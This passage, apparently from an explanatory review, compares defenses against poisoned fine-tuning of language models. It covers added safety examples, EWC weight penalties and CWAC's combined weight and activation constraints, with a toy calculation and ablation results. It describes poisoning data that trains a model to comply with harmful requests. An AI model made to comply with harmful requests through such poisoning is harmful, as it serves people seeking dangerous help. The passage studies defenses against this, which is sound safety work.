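Safety examples add the missing refusals to the loss, but the poisoned examples train the model in the opposite direction. In the one-weight model, suppose a tenth of the data complies with harmful requests and another tenth refuses them. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the model refuses half the time. Adding EWC with $\lambda = 1$ raises the refusal rate to 83%, compared with 78% for EWC without the safety examples, so the two could work well together. SafeInstr's protection weakened as the poisoned share grew, which is consistent with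 the two kinds of examples offsetting each other.

CWAC constrains both the weights and the model's internal activations. Its paper argues that constraining weights alone isn't enough, because the activations entering a layer can change even if that layer's weights don't. For a given prompt, this can happen only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so a strong enough penalty on every layer would prevent it. A weaker penalty may not, because small changes can build up across layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 5%, it would be almost five times as large after the last one.

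In the ablation, CWAC's weight constraint alone did better than most other defenses, and adding the activation constraint reduced harmful answers further. The combination also kept accuracy on the reviews at about 94%, even when half the data was poisoned. But it requires harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning and a separate network, trained on about 100 million tokens, to identify the activations to protect.
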